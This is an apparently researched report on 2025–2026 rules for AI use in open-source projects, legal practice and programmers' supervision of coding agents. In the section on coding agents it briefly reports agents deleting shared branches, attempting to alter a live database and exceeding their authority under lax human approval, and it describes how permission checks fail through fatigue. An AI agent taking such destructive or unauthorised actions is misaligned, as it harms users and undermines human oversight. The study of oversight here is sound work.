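The best count suggests that most open-source projects have not banned AI contributions, although Posch, contrasting them with Linux, describes most as having banned or heavily restricted them. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for rules on contributors' use of AI. They looked in AI policy files, general contributor guides and instruction files for coding agents, which are AI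 systems that carry out programming tasks themselves. They found rules in 245 projects, then added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux.

Each of the three researchers read and classified a third of the 281 policies. Two of them also independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements (90%).

| What contributors want to use AI for | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
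|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Reports of bugs and security problems | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Only 15 policies, including that of the programming language Zig, forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Policies that allow AI usually set conditions. About two thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the submission. In 43.4% of the policies, the contributor is explicitly accountable for the result, and the rest don't mention accountability.

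Projects are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. Maintainers can test code, but they often judge whether a contributor understands it by asking questions. If the contributor pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the reply, the maintainer learns nothing about the contributor. The developers of DuckDB, a database, say they may hide comments that they believe AI wrote.

These percentages describe only projects that have a policy. The search found a policy in about 12% of the 2,000 projects, though it could have missed rules kept on a separate website. Most popular projects may have no written rule on AI, and the survey can't show what their maintainers expect.

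*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers (Hora and Robbes, 2026), appeared in May and covered 118 policies from the top 1,000 projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI, 22% discouraged it, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop. Hora and colleagues take the rise in the share allowing AI, from 78% to 83.3%, as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The comparison can't show much more than that, because the later sample includes less popular projects and some chosen by hand, and the categories changed. The May study counted the social network Mastodon as discouraging AI because its maintainers "generally do not encourage" it, which is milder than forbidding it.

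### Nobody agrees on how to disclose

Projects disagree more about whether contributors must disclose AI use than about whether to allow it. Of the 281 policies, 48.8% require disclosure, 4.6% explicitly make it optional, and the rest don't mention it. The maintainers of ClickHouse, another database, compare AI to a keyboard and see no need for anyone to report using it. Python's maintainers appreciate disclosure but don't require it.

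Projects that want disclosure differ in what they ask for and where. Policies that specify a place usually name the pull request description, and less often the commit message. Some maintainers want the name of the tool, and others want a description of what it did. Many ask only about "significant" or "substantial" use without defining the term. Godot, a program for making games, is an exception because its maintainers presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial.

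Some of the rules contradict each other, so a practice accepted in one project can break the rules of another. Kafka, a system for moving data, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line that credits the AI tool, and some coding agents add one by default. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python package, tell contributors to delete any such line and "take full ownership of every line". As in Baronchelli's models, rival conventions coexist, and none has yet become the standard.

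Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, requires contributors to disclose AI use. They face no penalty for having used it, but maintainers will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. This makes disclosing AI use less risky and hiding it riskier. The rule works only if the maintainers' suspicions are mostly right, and a wrongly accused contributor has no obvious way to prove that they wrote the code themselves.

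### Slop and autonomous agents

Maintainers call a flood of low-quality AI submissions "slop". Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures in the 281 policies. The most common, with 91 cases, was closing pull requests with little or no review. Another 39 let maintainers ban or block the person, and 26 ruled out autonomous agents, which open pull requests without a person supervising them. The rest were rarer:

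- Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at once.
- Vitest, a testing tool, labels a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to have no human behind it, and closes it after three days unless a real person responds.
- Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who have submitted slop. The list blocks them from contributing again, and other projects can use it too.
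- PocketBase, a small server program, temporarily stopped taking pull requests from anyone except existing collaborators.

Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". Only about 9% of the policies explicitly ban them, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. It is more reasonable as a description of the policies' combined effect, because a contributor who must understand and explain a change can't leave everything to an agent. Just three policies accept a low level of human involvement.

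A few maintainers address agents directly. The llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models, instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. An agent might well obey, since coding agents usually read a project's instruction files before they start. But the instruction won't stop someone who tells an agent to ignore it, and that person is probably the most likely to send slop.

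Nobody has shown that these measures reduce slop, or how many useful contributors they drive away. A maintainer who closes pull requests without review saves time but never finds out which ones were good. The risk of being turned away is greatest for newcomers. The Mypy project, which develops a tool for checking Python code, closes pull requests from new contributors if the contributions are mostly AI-generated. Many of today's maintainers were once newcomers whose first attempts were clumsy.

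### Copied and revised within months

Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, from a wider group of 10,000 projects. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026, and by September they had revised about half at least once. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files include a clear reason for the change. The most common reasons were to tighten quality controls (8 commits) and to clarify disclosure (7). At least one project, NetBox, loosened its rules, replacing a prohibition on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

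Projects have also borrowed from each other. The policy of PostgREST, a database tool, matches the wording of Gentoo's 2024 ban almost exactly. Ghostty and RustPython share a sentence requiring disclosure of all AI use "in any form". The Python packages Requests and attrs both rule out "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", an autonomous agent that became popular in early 2026. The 281 policies therefore represent fewer than 281 separate decisions, as DiMaggio and Powell would have predicted. Copying is less worrying here than among universities, because maintainers see the results in their own pull requests and can change the rule the same week. Over ten months, the kernel's developers adopted a disclosure tag, shortened it, counted how many people used it and removed it.

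## Courts and bar regulators turn advice into enforceable duties, 2025 to 2026

Lawyers' rules change more slowly than the Linux kernel's because several bodies have to agree, but a lawyer who breaks one can lose the right to practise. Since 2025, California has been moving the duty to check AI output from advice towards its binding rules. Connecticut's courts already require everyone who files AI-generated material to check it. Citations to invented cases became rarer during 2026, probably more because of better software than because of the new duties.

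### How far the duty has moved in California

The State Bar of California licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers. In November 2023, it advised them to scrutinise AI output for accuracy, but this practical guidance was not binding.

The next step began on August 22, 2025, when the executive officer of the California Supreme Court directed the bar by letter to consider adding the guidance's principles to the comments to the Rules of Professional Conduct. The officer also directed the bar to consider advice on "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of tasks with little or no human involvement. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the letter. The letter's stated purpose was to make sure that lawyers across the state knew about the guidance, which is close to Judge Kang's reason for his 2023 order. The letter identified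 no gap in lawyers' existing duties.

The State Bar of California's ethics committee approved new comments to six rules of professional conduct in March 2026. LawNext (2026), a blog on legal technology, singled out the comment on competence, under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in a client's case. That comment had no exception for routine or low-stakes work. The committee took public comment until May 4 and approved a revised version on June 12. The bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the changes.

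| Rule | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Review and verify any output used for a client | Use professional judgment about what goes in and what comes out, and verify cited authorities |
| Communication | Tell clients enough to make informed decisions if AI poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep assessing, throughout the case, what the client needs to hear about AI |
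| Confidentiality | Entering information reveals it if there is a "material risk" of improper access or use | Entering information reveals it if there is a "substantial risk" of improper use |
| Candour to the court | Verify that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context" | Unchanged |
| Managing a firm | Make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI | Unchanged |
| Supervising assistants | Instruct and supervise staff in using AI | Unchanged |

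The June version broadens the competence requirements, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported, but it also narrows one of them. Lawyers would now have to think about what they type in as well as what they get back, but the explicit duty to verify would cover only cited authorities instead of all output. If a lawyer has AI summarise 300 emails, the March wording seems to require checking the whole summary. Under the June wording, the lawyer could reasonably read a sample of the emails and rely on the summary for the rest, much as the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion allows for contracts.

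### What discipline adds

As Mohebbi and Brewer point out, the committee proposed changing the comments to California's rules, not the text of the rules. Under those rules, comments guide interpretation but are not themselves a basis for discipline, so the bar would still have to prove that a lawyer broke the rule itself. LawNext therefore overstated the amendments' effect when it expected them to make AI-specific duties part of the enforceable rules.

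Proving a violation can be hard. California's competence rule covers lawyers who intentionally, recklessly, repeatedly or with gross negligence fail to do competent work, so one careless slip isn't enough. The candour rule prohibits *knowingly* making false statements to a court, and a lawyer who never looked up an invented case may not know it is invented. The new comments would help the bar mainly by making ignorance a weaker excuse, because it is easier to call a lawyer reckless for skipping a check that the official commentary spells out.

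Penalties range from a reproval, which is a formal reprimand, to disbarment, and none depends on the amendments. In April 2026 the bar publicised three disciplinary matters over AI misuse and fabricated authorities, all under the existing rules. The comments would therefore change little for court papers. They could matter more for work that no judge sees, because the June version also requires lawyers to verify authorities they cite to a client or to the other side. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations, but they may never see a private letter of advice that cites an invented case.

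The second round of public comment closed on August 6, 2026. The proposals still had to go to the bar's Board of Trustees and then to the Supreme Court, which makes the final decision.

Less of the advice on agents has become enforceable. LawNext noted that the March amendments did not mention agents explicitly, although the Supreme Court had asked about them. Most of what the committee wrote about agents is in the new practical guidance, which the board approved in May 2026 to replace the 2023 version. Under it, lawyers must not let an agent give legal advice or file court papers without meaningful supervision, and a lawyer must approve every document before it goes to a court. The more an agent does on its own, the stronger the lawyer's duty to oversee it. This is sensible, but the oversight uses up some of the time the agent saves, and the committee set no measure of how much is enough.

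### Solicitors in England and Wales

The English High Court said earlier, in June 2025, that guidance alone was insufficient and that the leaders of the profession had to make sure lawyers followed it. The court was dealing with two cases of false citations together. In one, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

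The Law Society, which represents solicitors, issued guidance for them in October 2026. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, not the Law Society, disciplines solicitors, so ignoring the guidance does not in itself break a rule. But a solicitor who ignores it may find it harder to argue that their work was competent.

The planned change to solicitors' statement of competence could carry more weight. The regulator uses this statement to describe what every solicitor must be able to do, and its code of conduct requires solicitors to keep their skills up to date. Rather like California's comments, the change would make a general duty more specific without creating a separate offence.

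### American courts adopt wider rules

Hundreds of American judges had issued orders or guidance on AI by November 2025, up from 28 orders in mid-2024. A more exact figure would not mean much, because trackers mix rulings on disputes in single cases with orders like Judge Starr's, which applied to everyone in his court. Ropes & Gray's tracker, for example, includes a November 2025 decision by Judge Selena Molina of Delaware about a plaintiff without a lawyer who seemed to have generated his filings with AI. Molina was worried about the practice but imposed no sanction, because nobody had clearly shown hallucinations or glaring misstatements.

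More recently, whole court systems have begun making rules. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, the state's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Anyone who doesn't could lose the case as a penalty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules, which requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That duty applies whatever tool produced the citation, much as Judge Rodriguez had suggested to the Fifth Circuit.

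Whether lawyers should have to disclose AI use in filings is still contested. Law Week Colorado's opinion piece *Rule 11 Is enough* makes much the same case against disclosure orders as Grossman, Grimm and Brown did in 2023. Courts and their critics now mostly agree on the duty to verify, but disagree about whether repeating it in orders does any good.

### Invented cases become rarer

The main evidence on that point is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He had the idea in April 2025, when he was discussing the limits of language models in law and realised how little data there was on hallucinations. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. By late November 2026 he had 2,334 cases, about 60% of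 them from that year.

| 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October 1 to about November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

The quarterly count fell 19% between the first and third quarters. The drop since then looks much steeper but is probably exaggerated, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, recorded 2,184 cases in the database as of October 10. The database grew by 150 cases over the next six weeks, but the fourth quarter had only 117, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. The autumn figures will likely rise too.

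Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion. An invented case therefore goes uncounted if nobody notices it, the parties settle first, or the judge ignores it. Judges may also write about fake citations less often as they get used to them, which would lower the count even if lawyers filed just as many.

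Courts may also rule on a brief many months after someone files it, so the fall in decisions over the summer partly reflects how people worked in the winter or spring.

Other changes should have raised the number of fake citations that courts report. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that check citations against the more than 18 million in its collection, so an opponent can find a fake in seconds. It also cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and fakes are easier to spot, yet courts report fewer of them, the risk per filing has probably fallen by more than 19%.

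Nobody has a good count of AI-assisted filings, so this can't be turned into a rate. Stanford researchers searched 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts for AI text, but the university acknowledges in the title of its summary that proving AI text is present is "another matter".

### Better tools, sanctions or training

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He calls hallucination "mostly a technical issue" and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. The technical explanation is plausible, because Schwartz's version of ChatGPT in 2023 had no database of cases, while a current assistant can search one before it answers. Answers based on such searches still contained errors 17% to 33% of the time in the tests that UNC Law Library cites, but those tests are of older products.

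The best argument for Charlotin's view is that most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom bar rules and law firm training don't reach. Just over 800 cases, a little more than a third, involve licensed lawyers. If lawyers accounted for 35% of the 462 cases in the first quarter, they had about 162. For lawyers alone to explain the drop of 86 cases by the third quarter, theirs would have had to fall by more than half. It is more likely that both groups improved, and the software is common to both.

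Comparing the two groups quarter by quarter would be a better test. If lawyers' cases fell much faster, that would suggest professional duties helped, but it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the better products firms can afford.

Sanctions are now severe enough to concern any lawyer who hears about them. A New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and he was fined and referred to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

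The timing is evidence against sanctions as the main cause. Judges had been punishing lawyers publicly since Mata v. Avianca in 2023, and the number of cases kept growing until 2026. The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. A fine can persuade a lawyer to check, but it has little effect on one who never suspects an error.

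Severe penalties may also encourage lawyers to hide what happened. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and, when the court demanded an explanation, said he had filed a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

The duty to check may still be useful. Charlotin's database doesn't include invented cases that lawyers catch before filing, so it can't distinguish a lawyer who checked more carefully because of a bar notice from one whose software made no mistake. Sanctions and training probably account for some of the improvement among lawyers, but the evidence doesn't show how much, and it gives regulators no basis for claiming most of the credit.

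### Real cases, false law

A November 2026 report in Texas Lawyer, a legal newspaper, raised the possibility that subtler errors are replacing invented cases. An AI draft can cite a real case for something the court never decided, or rely on a decision that a later court overturned. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

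These errors clearly happen, but it is harder to say whether they are increasing, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before AI and no one has counted how often. Charlotin's database can't be used to measure the trend either, because judges are much less likely to notice a misdescribed real case than a nonexistent one. But if AI writes a growing share of briefs and stops inventing cases, misdescribed cases will make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if each brief contains no more of them than before.

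They also make checking take longer. Confirming that 40 cited cases exist might take a minute each, or 40 minutes in total. Reading the relevant part of each case could take 15 minutes, or ten hours for the brief (both per-case times are guesses). The proposed California comment on candour would require that reading, because it covers authorities that a lawyer has misstated or taken out of context. Software can do most of the work of confirming that cases exist. A lawyer who only runs every citation through a database may honestly believe that they have met the duty.

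### Leiske v. Kidd

This kind of error occurred at a firm with a written AI policy, in a case before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. The dispute was over advancement, the payment of someone's legal costs while a case is still going on. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a judge's order of July 1, describes the events (Will, 2026).

Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief for the plaintiffs that was submitted to the court on January 22. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' side admitted that it had revised the text with generative AI and had not verified the citations. It attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

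It filed a corrected brief at the same time, but mostly just removed the quotation marks from the false statements. The new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. On January 29 the plaintiffs' side complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors privately before telling the judge.

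Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She wrote that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. Delaware's rule also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so she ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain themselves. She asked for a timeline of who typed the prompts, an account of how anyone checked the citations, and the firm's written policies.

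Brinsa describes the answers and Will's ruling of November 13. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and shorten arguments. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Since July 2025 the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics.

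Will fined Rollo $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, because she treated its safeguards as exceptional circumstances. She did not order more training because she considered it redundant for Rollo, who had taken several courses and led the firm's own. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another firm had asked to submit information about what it said were inconsistencies in the account.

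Rollo knew about hallucinations and had a policy that told him what to do, so lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, which weakens the case for training as the solution. The policy put an experienced lawyer in charge of the review but apparently did not stop him from filing before he had done it. A firm could require someone outside the case to confirm that a named lawyer has read each cited passage. That check would take billable hours on every brief, including the many that contain no errors.

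We can't tell from one failure how many others the policy prevented, because nobody outside the firm sees the briefs it got right. But the ruling gives firms a stronger reason to have a policy and train their staff than to find out whether either works. Will had a fair reason for sparing this firm, since punishing a firm that had taken precautions would discourage others from taking them. Before sparing a firm, a court could ask for more evidence, such as records showing that lawyers had made the checks the policy required.

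## How programmers came to supervise coding agents, 2025 to 2026

Richard Rollo had to remember to check one brief, but a programmer who uses a coding agent may have to decide dozens of times a day whether to check something. Each check guards against software that can delete files or send them elsewhere. In 2025 programmers formed two quite different norms about how much they should check. By late 2026 many of them approved individual actions with little scrutiny, and one of the main vendors had made approval by software the default.

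The habit matters more as agents spread. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

### Where a person can step in

A chatbot returns text, and the programmer decides what to do with it. A coding agent works in a loop. If the task is to fix a login error, a language model first asks for an action, such as reading a file or running a test. A program on the developer's computer carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then asks for the next one. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or somebody stops it. A person can step in at several points:

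| When | What the person does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Limits which folders and commands the agent can use | The agent misuses something it has access to |
| At the planning stage | Approves or rejects a written plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Before each action | Approves or refuses it | The person approves without reading |
| During the work | Interrupts or redirects the agent | The damage comes first |
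| Afterwards | Reviews the finished code | Some actions leave no trace in the code |

The last row shows why careful code review isn't enough, since an agent can fix the login error perfectly and still delete a customer file along the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

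### Unread code, and code a person can explain

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, described a way of programming he called "vibe coding". He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it and pasted error messages back in until the program worked. He thought this was fine for "throwaway weekend projects".

People soon used "vibe coding" to mean any programming with AI, and Simon Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He liked vibe coding for experiments that could hurt nobody. For serious software, his "golden rule" was that he would not commit code unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. If he had reviewed, tested and understood the code, he didn't think it mattered that a model had written it. Many open-source projects later asked their contributors to follow the same rule.

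The two norms are compatible as long as people keep projects whose bugs harm only their author, such as a homemade packing list, separate from software like a clinic's booking system, where bugs harm patients. But a weekend project can attract users, and there is no clear point at which it becomes serious.

Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he had stopped reviewing every line of agents' code, even in software for real use, because agents so often did routine jobs correctly. He compared this to working in a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code. But the comparison troubled him because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He felt guilty about not reviewing every line, so he evidently still believed in some version of the rule that he should.

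Other people would have trouble noticing such a change. Willison points out that a project with a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to be a sign that someone had taken care. He can now produce one in half an hour, and can't tell by looking whether such a project is good.

### What changes with experience

The largest records of how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers.

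Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The latter could be a better use of attention than approving many harmless commands.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* summed up the finding by saying they "don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of them, people were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked handing over control may also have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session, which would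 make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed.

People also supervised agents less on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The risk in most cases was low, since Claude, which did the classifying, labeled only 0.8% of actions irreversible.

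### 97 approvals in every hundred

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would approve that many if 97% of requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

An experiment gives a better idea of how closely people read permission requests. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

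The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own work would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes were as low at the start as at the end. An experiment by Yan, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), offers some independent support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

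In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The software allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the person. A quarter of sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off, and the new setting would add protection in those, but it removes some for a programmer who read every request. People could choose a different setting, and Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

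### What programmers say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more in 2026. About 48% of those asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code.

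Most respondents still paid some attention. In the survey, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69% interrupted or redirected agents. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers separately about reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not compensate with closer checks or more safeguards.

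Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may expose people to more incidents, so this doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. But it is a bad sign for policies that rely on warnings, as some judges' orders on AI did.

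Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. Still, the results help explain how experienced users can be both attentive and careless. Developers in Wu's survey mostly intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%), while only 34% mentioned a risky command. Programmers seem to watch whether the agent is building the right thing, but they are much worse at catching a single dangerous action among routine ones. Interrupting the agent afterwards may not restore what it deleted.

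Programmers show little sign of sharing a norm about how much supervision is enough. In Wu's survey, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for 2%. If programmers agreed on which work needs close supervision, the activity would matter more. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise describes oversight as "ad-hoc evolving practices".

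Programmers came closest to agreeing on when an agent should stop and ask. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted it to ask before changing critical or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at important milestones. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which a check-in might not catch.

### The Challenger comparison

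Willison thought his own habits had an element of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". The security researcher Johann Rehberger had applied the idea to AI companies in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes. Rehberger argued that companies were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security, and skipping human oversight because "it worked last time".

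Vaughan developed the concept by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a booster rocket. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

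The trouble had built up over years. Engineers found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, tried a fix and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept coming back. The damage they had accepted on one flight then became part of the standard for the next. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the pattern by three things working together:

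- **Repeated acceptance.** Engineers came to see damage as normal because it was frequent and no flight had failed.
- **A culture of production.** Schedules and budgets left no time for a thorough study of problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.
- **Structural secrecy.** Senior managers and safety staff knew about the damage but depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was.

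She found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years, and NASA had grown used to it.

Programmers face pressure to produce, like the interviewee with three hours left. They also draw conclusions from past success. If an agent takes one harmful action in every thousand, someone who approves 500 actions without reading them has about a 61% chance of seeing no harm, and could easily decide that reading them is pointless. Structural secrecy applies less closely. A manager usually sees the finished code but not the approvals behind it, and only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited what their agents did.

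The comparison works less well for permission requests. NASA's engineers studied each problem and formally accepted the risk, whereas someone who clicks through fifty requests has not judged anything. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which looks more like fatigue than a standard that shifts over years. Vaughan's concept better describes the change in Willison's code review, because he knew the rule and relaxed it a little each time the agent did well. Unlike NASA, though, he was justified in relaxing it somewhat, because coding agents were becoming more reliable. It is hard to know when such relaxation has gone too far.

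### Company rules and company pressure

Software companies often wrote their AI rules after developers had started using the tools. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 11 organisations in Sweden, Switzerland, India and the Netherlands. Only three reported a formal policy document. Most passed on the rules in conversation, by email or in a company announcement, sometimes as a single instruction not to share confidential information.

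Most of the companies also expected engineers to review and test a chatbot's output as they would any other code. Three companies, two in aviation and one in the car industry, kept chatbots out of software development. Two of the three still gave staff access to safer chatbots, because they knew they had limited control over what engineers used on their own. An IT services company blocked outside chatbots with a firewall and repeated its training every six months.

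Khojah and colleagues interviewed managers, so their findings can't show whether engineers followed the policies. The policies also covered chatbots, and mostly governed what people typed into them. A company could forbid staff to paste customer data into a chatbot and still have no rule about an agent that opens the customer database on its own.

Other employers stopped letting developers choose whether to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to start using AI tools. Employers who give such orders can easily measure whether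 people use AI, but not whether they check its work, and checking slows the output the orders are meant to increase.

Some companies added checks after something went wrong. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service was interrupted in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. Amazon blamed a person's overly broad access rights, not the AI, but it began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. This rule relies less on one person's attention, although fatigue can also affect the colleague's review.

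Companies can also set the level of supervision for all their employees. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automated check because engineers had tired of approving requests and were starting to bypass permissions entirely. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. These are a vendor's success stories, but they show that an employer can quickly replace hundreds of individual habits with one setting.

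### AGENTS.md

Developers also write rules for the agents themselves, in a file that an agent reads before starting work. The file gives an agent new to the project information it would otherwise lack, such as how to run tests, which folders to leave alone and when to ask the developers. At first, different agents read different files (Claude Code's was called CLAUDE.md), so a team that used three agents might have to keep three copies of the same instructions.

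During 2025 OpenAI, Google, Cursor and other makers of coding tools converged on the name AGENTS.md for a plain text file with no required contents. That December OpenAI handed the format to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. By then more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted the format.

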